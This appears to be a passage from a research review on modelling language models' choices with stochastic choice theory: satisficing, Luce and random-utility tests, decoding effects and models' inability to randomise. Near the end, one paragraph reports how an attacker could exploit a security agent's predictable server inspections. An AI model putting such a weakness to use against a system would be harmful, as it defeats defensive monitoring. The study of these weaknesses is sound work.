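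We can also learn little from the data about when the agent looks at unsatisfactory options. In the example, moving probability between the search orders abc, acb and cab does not change the choice frequencies, because a comes before b in all three.

Aguiar and colleagues note that all the menus with two or three options are enough to find the good-enough set. For ten options, that means 165 menus instead of all 1,013. With fewer menus, some options may remain unclassified. An option is certainly good enough if its share is strictly between 0 and 1 in at least one menu, and certainly not good enough if its share is 0 in at least one menu.

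Suppose a researcher has tested only {a, b}, where the agent picks a 40 percent of the time and b 60 percent, and {c, d}, where it always picks c. Then a and b are good enough and d is not, but c may or may not be. Testing {a, c} would settle this, because the agent will sometimes pick c over a only if c is good enough.

### Random and menu-dependent thresholds

An agent's standards might vary while its search order stays the same. *Satisficing with a variable threshold* (Kovach and Ülkü, 2020) models an agent that draws a threshold at random, goes through the menu in a fixed order, and takes the first option that reaches the threshold. If no option does, it chooses nothing.

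Suppose the list order is c, b, a, from worst to best. In 30 percent of draws all three options meet the threshold, in 30 percent only b and a do, in 30 percent only a does, and in 10 percent none does. On the full menu, each option has a share of 30 percent. Removing b raises a's share to 60 percent, because all of b's share goes to a, and c stays at 30 percent.

This happens because the agent stops at an earlier option before it reaches the later ones, so the later ones have no effect on how often it chooses the earlier ones. Under the Luce rule, by contrast, removing any option raises the shares of all the others. A random threshold with a fixed list therefore cannot produce Luce shares for three options that are all chosen some of the time, but a random search order can.

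However, a random threshold can produce the data that violate the first axiom. In one example, the list order is a, c, b, with a the best option and c the worst. If a always reaches the threshold, the agent takes a whenever it is available. If c reaches the threshold in half of the draws and b in all of them, the agent chooses b and c equally often when a is unavailable.

Kovach and Ülkü show that their model is a special case of random utility. Choice frequencies do not fully identify the preferences and list order in general, but they do in a more specialised version of the model. Varying the threshold can provide information about the ranking that a fixed threshold does not, because a high threshold separates options that would all pass a low one.

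*Decisions over Sequences* (2022) distinguishes models that infer the search order from those that treat it as an observable list. In an experiment with a language model, the researcher sets the order of the options in the prompt, so the list is observable, but the model may not consider the options in that order. *A model of stochastic choice from lists* uses choices from lists that present the same options in different orders. In its model, the agent looks at a random number of options from the top of the list and then chooses among those it has seen. If it always takes the best of these, the best option's share of choices when it is listed fifth equals the chance that the agent looks at five or more options. Moving that option down the list would show how far the agent usually searches.

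The threshold could also depend on the menu. In *Adaptive stochastic search*, Aguiar and Kimya (2019) model an agent whose threshold is fixed for each menu and whose search order is random. Suppose *a* is better than *b*, but both meet the threshold when they are the only options, and the agent chooses each half the time. Adding an inferior option *c* might raise the threshold so that only *a* meets it. The share of *a* would then rise from 50 to 100 percent.

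Psychologists call this an attraction effect, meaning that an inferior option increases the share of a better one that resembles it. Aguiar and Kimya show that their model can also produce a compromise effect, in which an option gains share because a new, more extreme option makes it look moderate. The model is more general than random utility and allows violations of regularity, but choice data can still contradict it.

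If the search distribution is the same for every menu, regularity can fail only if some option has a share of zero in one of the two menus. If all the shares are positive, every option is good enough, so the agent chooses the first one it finds in its random search, and these choices satisfy regularity. A rise in the share of a from 67 to 75 percent when c is added, with all the shares positive, therefore requires a change in the search distribution.

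The models differ on four patterns of choice:

| Pattern | Random search, fixed threshold, search can vary by menu | Random search, fixed threshold, one search distribution | Random threshold, fixed list | Menu-dependent threshold, one search distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a always wins, and b and c share the choices when a is absent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Luce shares, all positive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
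| Adding c raises a from 67% to 75%, all shares positive | Yes | No | No | No |
| a and b have equal shares, but a always wins once c is added | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns assume full support and no ties.

### Random attention

An agent may also choose differently because it overlooks some of the options. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, describe an agent with no threshold, which notices each option with a certain probability and takes the best one it has noticed. These probabilities are independent of each other and do not depend on the menu. If the agent notices nothing, it takes a default action, such as leaving the shop. With γ(a) for the chance of noticing a,

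p(a, A) = γ(a) × [product of (1 − γ(b)) over all options b in A that are better than a].

In one of their examples, a is the best option and c the worst, but the agent notices a with probability 4/9, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 9/10. The resulting shares are:

| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 44% | 28% | 25% | 3% |
| {a, b} | 44% | 28% | – | 28% |
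| {a, c} | 44% | – | 50% | 6% |
| {b, c} | – | 50% | 45% | 5% |

In {a, c}, the worst option, c, has a larger share than the best, a, because the agent is much more likely to notice c. The ranking is still visible in how the shares change across menus. The share of a is the same in all three of its menus, since adding a worse option never affects the share of a better one, but removing a multiplies the shares of b and c by 1.8. This one-way effect lets Manzini and Mariotti recover the whole ranking and every attention probability from complete data.

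Satisficing with one search distribution can produce this pattern, but the Luce rule cannot, because under that rule removing b or c would have to raise the share of a. Aguiar and colleagues point out that the attention model always gives every option a positive share, so it satisfies both of their axioms, and that it is also a special case of random utility. The same frequencies could therefore come from a satisficer that considered every option good enough, in which case they would depend only on how the agent searches and not on how it ranks the options.

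The default action is important for recovering the ranking. Manzini and Mariotti also consider an agent that looks again until it notices something, so it always chooses an option. With only two options, the ranking can be impossible to determine from the choice frequencies. Suppose the agent chooses a 60 percent of the time and b 40 percent. This happens if a is better and the agent notices a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 2/3, but also if b is better and the probabilities are 3/4 for a and 1/3 for b. An experiment that tells a language model to answer A or B has the same difficulty, so a "neither" option would be useful for testing Manzini and Mariotti's model.

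The probability of noticing an option also has to be the same in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if that probability can change freely between menus, the model fits any data with positive shares, whichever ranking the researcher assumes.

*A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) uses a weaker restriction and also allows preferences to vary. It requires that the probability of considering exactly a given set of options, meaning that the agent compares those options and no others, does not rise when the menu grows. This assumption comes from work on random attention with a single ranking. The paper also requires the distribution of preferences to be the same for every menu. The two requirements exclude some choice data only when combined, and the paper provides a statistical test of the combination.

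A satisficer's consideration set contains everything it examines before it stops. In a larger menu, the agent may examine a new option before it stops, so it is less likely to examine exactly the same set as before. Kashaev and Aguiar show that satisficing meets their requirements if the threshold is fixed, or if it is random with the same distribution in every menu. The requirement on consideration sets can fail if the threshold or the search distribution depends on the menu. Their test allows agents to overlook options in ways that random utility rules out, so it is a possible next step for data that fail random utility.

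### A model that can be fitted to attributes

The models above treat each option as a separate object, so they cannot predict the share of an option that the agent has never seen. *The Stochastic Satisficing model* (González-Valdés and Ortúzar, 2018) instead derives a formula that researchers can fit to choices between options with measured attributes. The agent takes the first satisfactory option. Following Simon's idea of partial pay-offs, it judges different aspects of an option separately instead of combining them into one score.

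The satisficing formula can represent non-compensatory choices, in which a strength in one attribute cannot make up for a weakness in another. For example, a buyer might reject any laptop with too little memory, however cheap it is. The utility function that Buchanan and Foster fitted to portfolios cannot represent such choices, because a high enough return can always compensate for additional risk. The satisficing formula can also represent an attribute that stops mattering once there is enough of it.

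González-Valdés and Ortúzar tested the model on synthetic data and concluded that its estimates are likely to be unbiased and consistent at fairly common sample sizes. On real data, the model could also reproduce the constant trade-offs between attributes that a standard linear utility function assumes. They consider it a good description of satisficing for simple datasets. However, a good fit is weaker evidence of satisficing than passing the axioms with some shares at zero, because a formula this flexible may also fit the choices of an agent that compares every option.

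## Can satisficing be detected when every option has some chance of being chosen?

A researcher can detect satisficing in such data, but not from pooled choice shares alone. The two satisficing axioms depend on which options an agent never chooses, and a language model sampled without truncation has some chance of choosing any of them. The listing order behind each answer is more informative, because a satisficer that reads from the top should nearly always take the first good-enough option. An agent that favours early positions can look much the same, but unlike a satisficer, it will eventually switch to a later option if that option improves enough. No published study appears to fit a satisficing model directly to a language model's sampled choices, although papers on simulated markets have described their agents as satisficing.

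### Full support and false zeros

The axioms of Aguiar and colleagues rule nothing out when every option in every menu has a positive probability of being chosen, so every Luce chooser satisfies them. Luce assumed positive probabilities only for choices between two options, but *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* explains that, given the Choice Axiom, this is equivalent to positive probabilities in every menu.

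In practice, some options are never chosen. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop from a mock website that showed eight products in random positions, and found that the models never selected some brands of stapler. Those brands may have fallen below a satisficing threshold. But they may also have had a small chance of being chosen and not come up in the sample, or the decoder may have removed the tokens that led to them.

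Truncation can make a Luce chooser look exactly like a satisficer. Suppose x, y and z have weights of 6, 6 and 1. At temperature 1 without truncation, z has a share of 8 percent in the full menu and 14 percent against either x or y alone. Now suppose the researcher asks for a one-token answer at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings recommended for Qwen3's reasoning mode. The lower temperature reduces z's share to 4.8 percent in each pair. The other option then has just over 95 percent, so top-p discards z. It also discards z from the full menu, where x and y together have 97.5 percent. As a result, x and y split the choices evenly and z is never chosen, as if the agent had a threshold between y and z.

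The same settings can also make a Luce chooser fail. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, top-p removes z from the full menu and from the pair with x, but z is still chosen 14 percent of the time against y. This random choice between y and z violates the first axiom, because z no longer has a positive share in every menu. Without truncation, the same agent would pass trivially.

A low temperature creates near-zero shares even if the decoder keeps every token. With weights of 6, 3 and 1 for x, y and z, a temperature of 0.25 reduces y's share of choices from the full menu from 30 to 6 percent and z's from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A few dozen answers might then all be x, which would make the agent look like a maximiser. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids both problems. Any remaining zeros are then due to sample size, but the researcher still has to decide how to interpret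 small positive shares.

### Cutoffs, error rates and temperatures

The simplest remedy is to treat any share below a cutoff as zero, but the conclusion can depend entirely on the cutoff. The table shows the results of three cutoffs for the same Luce chooser, with weights of 6, 3 and 1 for x, y and z. This chooser picks z 10 percent of the time from the full menu, 14 percent against x and 25 percent against y.

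| Cutoff | Where z counts as never chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nowhere | Passes trivially |
| 12% | Full menu only | Fails the first axiom |
| 27% | Every menu | Passes, with x and y good enough |

A fixed cutoff also becomes harder to meet as the menu grows. If twenty options are equally likely to be chosen, each has a 5 percent chance, so a cutoff of 6 percent would treat all of them as never chosen.

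An explicit error rate is better because researchers can estimate its size from the data. *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2020) discusses a "tremble" model, in which the agent takes its best option with probability 1 − γ and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu. If researchers add the same kind of error to satisficing, a small share for z no longer contradicts the model.

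The error rate needs a limit, though, because with a high enough rate the model will fit almost any data. Apesteguia and Ballester applied the tremble model to 87 people's choices between lotteries and obtained a γ of 0.51, meaning that a random pick replaced the preferred option about half the time. A language model's errors are also probably not uniform. The softmax gives more probability to options with higher logits, so an option that narrowly misses the threshold may well be chosen more often than a terrible one. Researchers should check how errors are distributed across options before relying on a single error rate.

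Apesteguia and Ballester's own measure makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. They divide the choice probabilities into a part that the theory generates and a residual that can take any form,

p = λ · (choice probabilities that fit the theory) + (1 − λ) · (residual),

and report the largest possible λ. For the lottery data, λ was 0.51 for a single fixed ranking, 0.68 once trembles were allowed, and 0.74 for the Luce rule. To find λ for one version of a theory, they divide each observed share by the predicted share and take the smallest ratio. They then choose the version for which this smallest ratio is largest.

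Repeating the test at several temperatures is of limited help because, for one-token answers, the choice probabilities at one temperature already determine those at every other. A higher temperature makes rare choices easier to observe. If z has a probability of 0.1 percent against x at temperature 1, it has about 3 percent at temperature 2, and a few hundred draws will probably include it. Observing z would show that its absence from an earlier sample was due to sample size, but not whether z is below a threshold or merely has a low weight. If the model reasons first, each temperature also changes the mix of reasoning traces, so runs at different temperatures are not repeated measurements of one set of choice probabilities.

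### Sorting the answers by listing order

Suppose x and y are good enough, z is not, and a satisficer reads the list from the top. If the researcher uses all six listing orders equally often, x comes before y in half of them, so the pooled shares of x and y are both one half. A Luce chooser with equal weights for x and y and a tiny weight for z would have almost the same pooled shares. But within any one order, the satisficer's choice is nearly certain, while the Luce chooser still splits about evenly between x and y.

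Suppose a model is sampled 300 times, 50 for each of the six orders of x, y and z, and only x and y are acceptable. In every order, the model chooses the first acceptable option 47 times, the other acceptable option once and z twice. Across all six orders, it chooses the first acceptable option 282 times, the other acceptable option 6 times and z 12 times. Pooled by option, the counts are 144 for x, 144 for y and 12 for z.

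We can compare the two theories by their log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a theory gives to the observed choices, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit. Let the satisficer make an error 6 percent of the time, split equally between the two options it should not have chosen. (This is the same as a tremble rate of 9 percent, since a random pick from three options is correct a third of the time.) Its log-likelihood is

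282 · ln 0.94 + 18 · ln 0.03 ≈ −80.6.

The Luce rule fits best with weights proportional to the pooled counts, which give x and y 48 percent each and z 4 percent in every order:

288 · ln 0.48 + 12 · ln 0.04 ≈ −250.0.

The difference of 169 is very large, and it comes entirely from knowing the order. If the researcher had kept only the totals for x, y and z, the satisficing model would predict pooled shares of 48.5, 48.5 and 3 percent, and its log-likelihood would be −250.5, slightly worse than the Luce rule's.

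The errors in this example are also reasonably even. There are 6 of one kind and 12 of the other, whereas equal splitting predicts 9 of each, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Even a model with a separate probability for every option in every order could not raise the log-likelihood above −79.5.

Apesteguia and Ballester's measure leads to the same conclusion. Satisficing accounts for 94 percent of the choices. The Luce rule can account for at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 percent of them, because it has to predict the same shares for every order, but x's share falls to 2 percent in some orders, y's falls to 2 percent in others, and z's is always 4 percent.

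The two orders that begin with z are especially useful, because an agent that took the top option would choose z in both. They are also evidence against the agent in *A model of stochastic choice from lists*, which chooses among a random number of options from the top of the list. In the order zxy, x is chosen 94 percent of the time, so such an agent must look at two or more options at least that often. It would then see both x and y at least 94 percent of the time in the orders xyz and yxz, so x's share could differ by at most 6 percentage points between them, but the observed shares are 94 and 2 percent.

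This comparison assumes that the satisficer reads from the top. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the shop page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A researcher should try several reading orders, ideally using half the data to choose among them and the other half to test the fit. If the model's search order varies at random even when the list is fixed, its choices from that list will vary more and the test will be weaker.

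### A Luce rule with position weights

Ordinary Luce is an easy opponent, because it has no way to represent an effect of listing order. *The Order-Dependent Luce Model* provides a stronger one. It keeps the idea that an option's probability is proportional to its utility, but lets that utility depend on where the option stands in the order. *Decision4Rec* (2026), which uses an AI decision model to rank recommendations, has a simple version that a researcher could fit to choice frequencies:

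P(option in position k) = v·b_k / [sum of v·b over all positions].

Here v is the weight of the option in each position, and b is the multiplier for the position, with b₁ = 1. The system gives the decision model each choice twice, in different random orders, and estimates the weights that best fit the model's answers.

When fitted to the 300 draws, this rule gives the second position a multiplier of about 0.21 and the third about 0.016. The weight of z is about 0.029 times that of x or y. The table shows how many of the 50 choices in a given order each theory predicts for each option. Each cell lists the counts for the first acceptable option, the other acceptable option, and z, in that sequence.

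| Position of z | Observed | Satisficing with 6% errors | Luce | Luce with position weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 47 / 1 / 2 | 47 / 1.5 / 1.5 | 24 / 24 / 2 | 41.4 / 8.6 / 0.0 |
| Middle | 47 / 1 / 2 | 47 / 1.5 / 1.5 | 24 / 24 / 2 | 48.9 / 0.8 / 0.3 |
| First | 47 / 1 / 2 | 47 / 1.5 / 1.5 | 24 / 24 / 2 | 41.1 / 3.2 / 5.7 |
| Log-likelihood | | −80.6 | −250.0 | −116.3 |

Position weights remove most of the Luce rule's disadvantage. Some misfit remains because the second position needs a fairly large multiplier for x to be chosen more often than z in the order zxy, but with that multiplier the rule predicts y too often in the order xyz, where y is second.

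This result does not show that satisficing is the better theory, however, because only the satisficer had an error rate. If the rival also picks at random 9 percent of the time, its weights no longer have to explain the errors and can be far more extreme. With multipliers of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001, and a weight for z one millionth of that for x or y, the first acceptable option is almost certain to win in every order, apart from the random picks. The rival's log-likelihood is then also about −80.6. More draws of the same menu would not separate the two theories, because they now predict the same shares.

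### Improving a later option

The two theories predict different results when a later option improves. Suppose the model nearly always chooses x when the options are listed in the order xyz, and y is then improved in steps, for example by lowering its price. A satisficer with a fixed threshold still stops at x, so the improvement makes no difference. Under the position-weighted Luce rule, each improvement raises the weight of y, which must eventually exceed the weight of x.

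How much y must improve to be chosen as often as x depends on the position weights. If the multiplier for the second position is 0.21, y needs 4.8 times the weight of x, and if it is 0.001, y needs 1,000 times the weight. It is therefore only weak evidence for satisficing if a small discount on y does not lead the model to choose it.

Estimates by Allouah and colleagues suggest how large a realistic position effect is. They generated 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags of eight products, and fitted a logit with position effects to the choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.4. A product in the bottom row could offset this disadvantage with a price cut of about 53 percent or an extra quarter of a star in its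 rating. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a price cut of about 15 percent would offset the disadvantage of being in the bottom row.

If the logit held over so wide a range, cutting y's price by 90 percent would multiply the odds of choosing it by about 42 for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that still chose x after a cut of that size would need a position effect far stronger than the row effects in this study. The researcher should also ask the model separately which option is the better buy, to check that it has registered the improvement. A language model reads the whole list before it starts to answer, so the test shows whether y's improvement affects the choice, not whether the model has read about it.

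If the model switches to y, this rules out only a fixed threshold. A menu-dependent threshold like Aguiar and Kimya's could rise as y improves, until x is no longer good enough.

### Evidence from shopping agents

Another experiment by Allouah and colleagues comes close to the improved-option test. They gave the agents listings that were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating or a lower price. A satisficer that finds the ordinary listings good enough takes the first listing it examines, so with eight listings in random positions it misses the better one 87.5 percent of the time. If the ordinary listings are not good enough, it always chooses the better one.

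With a rating advantage of 0.1 stars, Gemini 2.0 Flash never missed the better listing. GPT-4.1 missed it about 15 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 percent and GPT-4o about 72 percent. A satisficer could produce the intermediate rates if it found the ordinary listings good enough in some product categories and not in others. But the agents made fewer mistakes when the advantage was larger, with markedly fewer at a 10 percent discount than at a 1 percent discount. A satisficer that has already stopped at an ordinary listing should not be affected by the quality of a listing it hasn't examined, so these results look more like an imperfect attempt to compare all the listings.

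The prompt probably contributed to this, because its instructions to examine the whole screenshot carefully and explain how each product performed on the agents' criteria amount to instructions to optimise. These models are also more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by contrast, concluded that its agents were satisficing with the first acceptable offer. In its simulated market, assistant agents contacted restaurants or contractors, received proposals and paid for one. Their instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, but they accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third.

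This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the acceptance rates alone do not establish it. A strong preference for early proposals would produce the same rates whether or not the agent had a threshold. If the proposals were equally good, an agent would lose nothing by taking the first. A better test would have a later business offer a much lower price. It would also make some first proposals unacceptable, to see whether the agents passed over them.

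The study also shows that it matters which order a researcher records. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses regardless of their positions in the search results, but each model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, so an analysis sorted by search position would have missed the effect. Another advantage of marketplace experiments is that much of the search is visible in the agents' messages. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. A researcher could use these records, as Caplin, Dean and Martin used their subjects' successive selections, to see whether an agent stops as soon as it finds an offer above some fixed level.

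*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses "satisficing" in a different sense from Simon's. In one of its examples, an untrained selling agent receives opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 and immediately pursues the highest bidder, without finding out that another buyer has a budget of $40.11. The agent stops exploring too soon, but it chooses its buyer by comparing the bids, which Simon's satisficer would not need to do.

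None of these studies estimates a threshold and a search order from repeated choices. The position-weighted logit is therefore better supported as a description of how such agents choose, but this is partly because nobody has tested it against a satisficing model on the same data.

### What a failed random utility test rules out

Random utility fails in the watch experiment by Chang and colleagues, which rules out a fixed-threshold satisficer that reads each shuffled list from the top. It also rules out one that searches by position in any other pattern, and one that looks at certain watches first because they stand out, provided that this tendency is the same in every menu.

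If the agent searches by position alone and every order is equally likely, each good-enough option is equally likely to be reached first, so all of them must have the same pooled share. Three good-enough watches would each get a third. A researcher can check this stronger implication without the full random utility test. Clearly unequal shares would mean that the content of the options affects the search or that the agent is not satisficing with a fixed threshold.

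Adding a constant tremble rate γ does not make satisficing detectable. Picking uniformly at random from any menu is a random utility model in which all rankings are equally likely. An agent that satisfices with probability 1 − γ and picks at random with probability γ therefore follows a mixture of two random utility models, which is also a random utility model.

The error has to be a random pick from the whole menu for this argument to work. Suppose instead that the agent makes an error exactly 6 percent of the time in every menu and never lands on the correct option when it does. Let a be the only good-enough option, and let b be the best of the others, c and d. The shares of b are then 94 percent in {b, c}, 3 percent in {a, b, c}, 94 percent in {b, c, d} and 2 percent in the full menu. The Block-Marschak sum for b in {b, c} is

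0.94 − 0.03 − 0.94 + 0.02 = −0.01,

which random utility does not allow. The violation is small, but it shows that a rejection can depend on how the errors behave.

Errors that become more common in longer lists could have a larger effect. If an agent picks at random 2 percent of the time when it has two options and 50 percent of the time when it has ten, the share of an option it never chooses deliberately rises from 1 to 5 percent, which violates regularity. The watch menus ranged from pairs to much longer lists, so a fixed-threshold satisficer whose error rate rises with list length could still explain the results.

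The rejection also does not rule out a threshold or a search distribution that depends on the menu. Pooled shares test such flexible theories poorly, but sorting the answers by listing order works even if the threshold changes between menus, because each menu can be analysed separately. If a model chooses whichever of x and y is listed first when they are the only options, both meet the threshold in that menu. If it then chooses x in every order of {x, y, z}, the threshold has apparently risen above y.

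The watch experiment would suit this analysis. It includes all 153 pairs and 816 sets of three, with 2,000 answers to each menu, or on average about 1,000 for each order of a pair and 333 for each order of a set of three. If the listing orders were saved with the answers, a researcher could see whether choices within each order are nearly certain and whether the set of good-enough watches changes from one menu to the next.

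## Can a language model randomise on purpose?

Language models can randomise on purpose if they have a source of random numbers, but they usually fail without one. When a researcher repeatedly asks a reasoning model, in fresh conversations, to choose an option with a probability of one third, the model almost never chooses it. Prompting the model to write a random string and calculate its choice from it also helps, as does training it to match stated probabilities.

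Stochastic choice data can look like a deliberate mixture when they are not. If a model picks x in 60 of 100 conversations, the tally does not show that the model chose that probability. The frequencies may still reflect preferences, as GPT-4o's did when it moved gradually from Pampers to Huggies as the price rose. But a researcher who interprets them as a mixed strategy, which is a plan to choose each option with a certain probability, needs evidence that the model can carry out such a plan.

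### Following a stated probability

The simplest test is to tell the model what probability to use. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster asked six models to choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100. Three of the models were open-weight (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each prompt had 12 versions, one for every combination of three letter pairs, two assignments of letters to options and two listing orders. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times.

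When the models reasoned first and the two instructed probabilities were unequal, they nearly always chose the more probable option. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini always did. Luna chose the less probable one in 6 of 960 answers, where following the instructions would have produced about 166, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840, where it would have produced about 666. When the probabilities were equal (π = 1/2), the models chose the letter named in the instruction between 51 percent (Gemini) and 90 percent (Nemotron) of the time. Even Gemini's 51 percent was an average of 35 percent when that letter was listed first and 67 percent when it was listed second.

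The open-weight models also answered without reasoning, and those results varied more. Gemma still always took the likelier option. Nemotron favoured the named letter at every probability, and chose it 56 percent of the time even when π was 1/100. Qwen came closest to the instructed probabilities. It took the less likely option in 14.7 percent of its answers, close to the 17.3 percent that the instructions implied, but it did not track the individual targets well. It chose the named letter about 18 percent of the time at π = 1/100 and only 12 percent at π = 1/10. Reasoning raised Qwen's mean error over the nine targets from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

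The reasoning traces suggest why. In many of them, the model invents the result of a random draw, such as a die roll. Foster's keyword search found an imagined result in 82 percent of Nemotron's answers and 65 percent of Gemma's, yet Gemma never ended up with the less likely option. An invented number is a series of tokens, and models produce some numbers much more often than others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent of calls.

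In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 calls for each value of p. The share of "1" stayed close to zero while p was below one half and jumped to nearly 100 percent above it. Seven other models showed the same jump. The stated probability also outweighed the models' bias toward particular words. When the prompt gave "sun" and "moon" equal odds, Gemini chose "sun" far more often, but when it gave "sun" 49 percent, Gemini never chose it.

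### Why temperature does not help

To check whether the temperature was too low, Yang and Zhang raised it to 2, the highest setting that Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed, but the step remained. Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models when they answered immediately. Qwen's mean error fell from 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, then rose slightly to 9.5 at 1.25. Gemma's error changed by less than a point between 0.25 and 1.5, and it never chose the less likely option. At higher temperatures, too many answers were invalid for the results to be usable.

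Adjusting the temperature can fail to produce a requested split because the softmax only divides the logits by it. Jang and colleagues found that the top two logits in GPT-4o differed by more than 14 on some targets. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, after that division, so the temperature would have to be near 17, and the API allows at most 2. Different targets would also need different temperatures. Changing the temperature only moves the shares of two options towards or away from one half, so it cannot correct a model that favours the wrong option.

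### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

These failures occur even when the model understands the request. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target of 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target shares. They tested eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including two that made the model reason, and the average distance over five tasks was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they instead asked for the whole distribution, or a list of examples that followed it, the distance was 0.03.

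That comparison favours the descriptions, because the prompt had already stated the distribution and the model mostly had to repeat it. In a more informative test, GPT-4o had to use its own knowledge to supply the distribution of answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its descriptions were on average 0.22 away from the real results, while answers collected one at a time from 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away.

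Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same gap in Gemini and Qwen3 models. They made 1,024 separate calls for each distribution, asking for a random digit, a random number between 0 and 1, or a draw from a bell curve. The reasoning traces showed that the models understood the targets well, but the samples from all four models they report failed statistical tests. No top-p or top-k setting fixed this, nor did temperatures as high as 10.

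They also show how an attacker could exploit this failure. A model acting as a security agent was instructed to inspect one of four servers, selecting each with equal probability. If it did so, an attacker who knew its habits would succeed 75 percent of the time. Against three recent Gemini models, an attacker who chose the server that the model inspected least would have succeeded 97 to 99.9 percent of the time.

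Models score even lower on harder targets. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) wrote 448 sampling problems for *UnpredictaBench*, some of which describe a random process in words or code without naming the distribution. They compared 100 of a model's answers to each problem with the true distribution, and leniently failed the model only if the p-value was below 0.0001. No model passed more than 40 percent of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent. Reasoning raised some scores, unlike in Foster's task, perhaps because many of these problems require the model to work out the distribution first.

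Much of the problem comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Jang and colleagues found that the average distance from the target rose from about 0.20 in three base models to between 0.34 and 0.54 in the assistants built from them. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over successive stages. Gu and colleagues measured the token probabilities when a model was asked for a random digit. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between 6 and 14 percent, while the post-trained version gave 69 percent to the digit 3. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that number choices became less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 usable pairs of models. A plausible cause is that most training rewards one answer at a time, so a model does best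 by repeating whichever answer scores highest. The base models were not reliable either. In Jang's experiment, all three failed on the two uneven targets with five options.

### A game that calls for randomising

A model might still randomise when it has a reason to. Foster tested this with matching pennies, a game in which Row wins by matching the other player and Column wins by not matching. The table gives the prizes to Row and Column, in multiples of a base prize.

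| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other gains nothing by favouring either action. Let r be the probability that Row plays Top. Column expects r + 2(1 − r) from Left and 2r + (1 − r) from Right, which are equal when r = 1/2. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising k makes Top more rewarding for Row, but it should only make Column play Left less often, without changing how often Row plays Top.

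Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8, and had each model play both roles against an unnamed participant. The prompt mentioned neither equilibrium nor randomising. Foster then regressed the choice of Top on the logarithm of k, which should give a slope of zero. With reasoning, all six models had slopes between 0.33 and 0.36, so each doubling of k raised the share of Top by roughly 24 percentage points. At k = 8, the models chose Top 95 to 99.7 percent of the time.

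People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of subjects chose Top in the equivalent game. Groups of people often come close to equilibrium in such games even though individuals do not, and professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer than laboratory subjects. People and models resemble each other less when the probabilities are known. People tend to choose an option about as often as it is likely to pay off (probability matching), whereas the models nearly always chose the likelier option. In another experiment that Foster cites, 29 percent of subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin toss decide between two lotteries.

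At k = 2, all six models almost always chose the action listed first when playing as Row. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its answers, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen in 1,432, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. Because Top was listed first in half of the prompts, each model's pooled share of Top was within about a point of 50 percent, as it would be if the model were playing the equilibrium.

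A model can choose an action at close to the equilibrium rate without trying to randomise, even when the listing order has little effect. As Column at k = 8, Gemma chose Left 15 percent of the time and Haiku 17 percent, compared with 12.5 percent in equilibrium. Foster read 10 of Gemma's Column answers and 20 of Haiku's from the games with k = 4 and k = 8, half choosing Left and half Right. Neither model tried to mix in any of them. When the models chose Right, they did so because it had the larger equilibrium probability. When they chose Left, they reasoned that both actions would earn the same and broke the tie using the players' combined earnings. The frequencies in these games therefore depended on how often the models used each argument.

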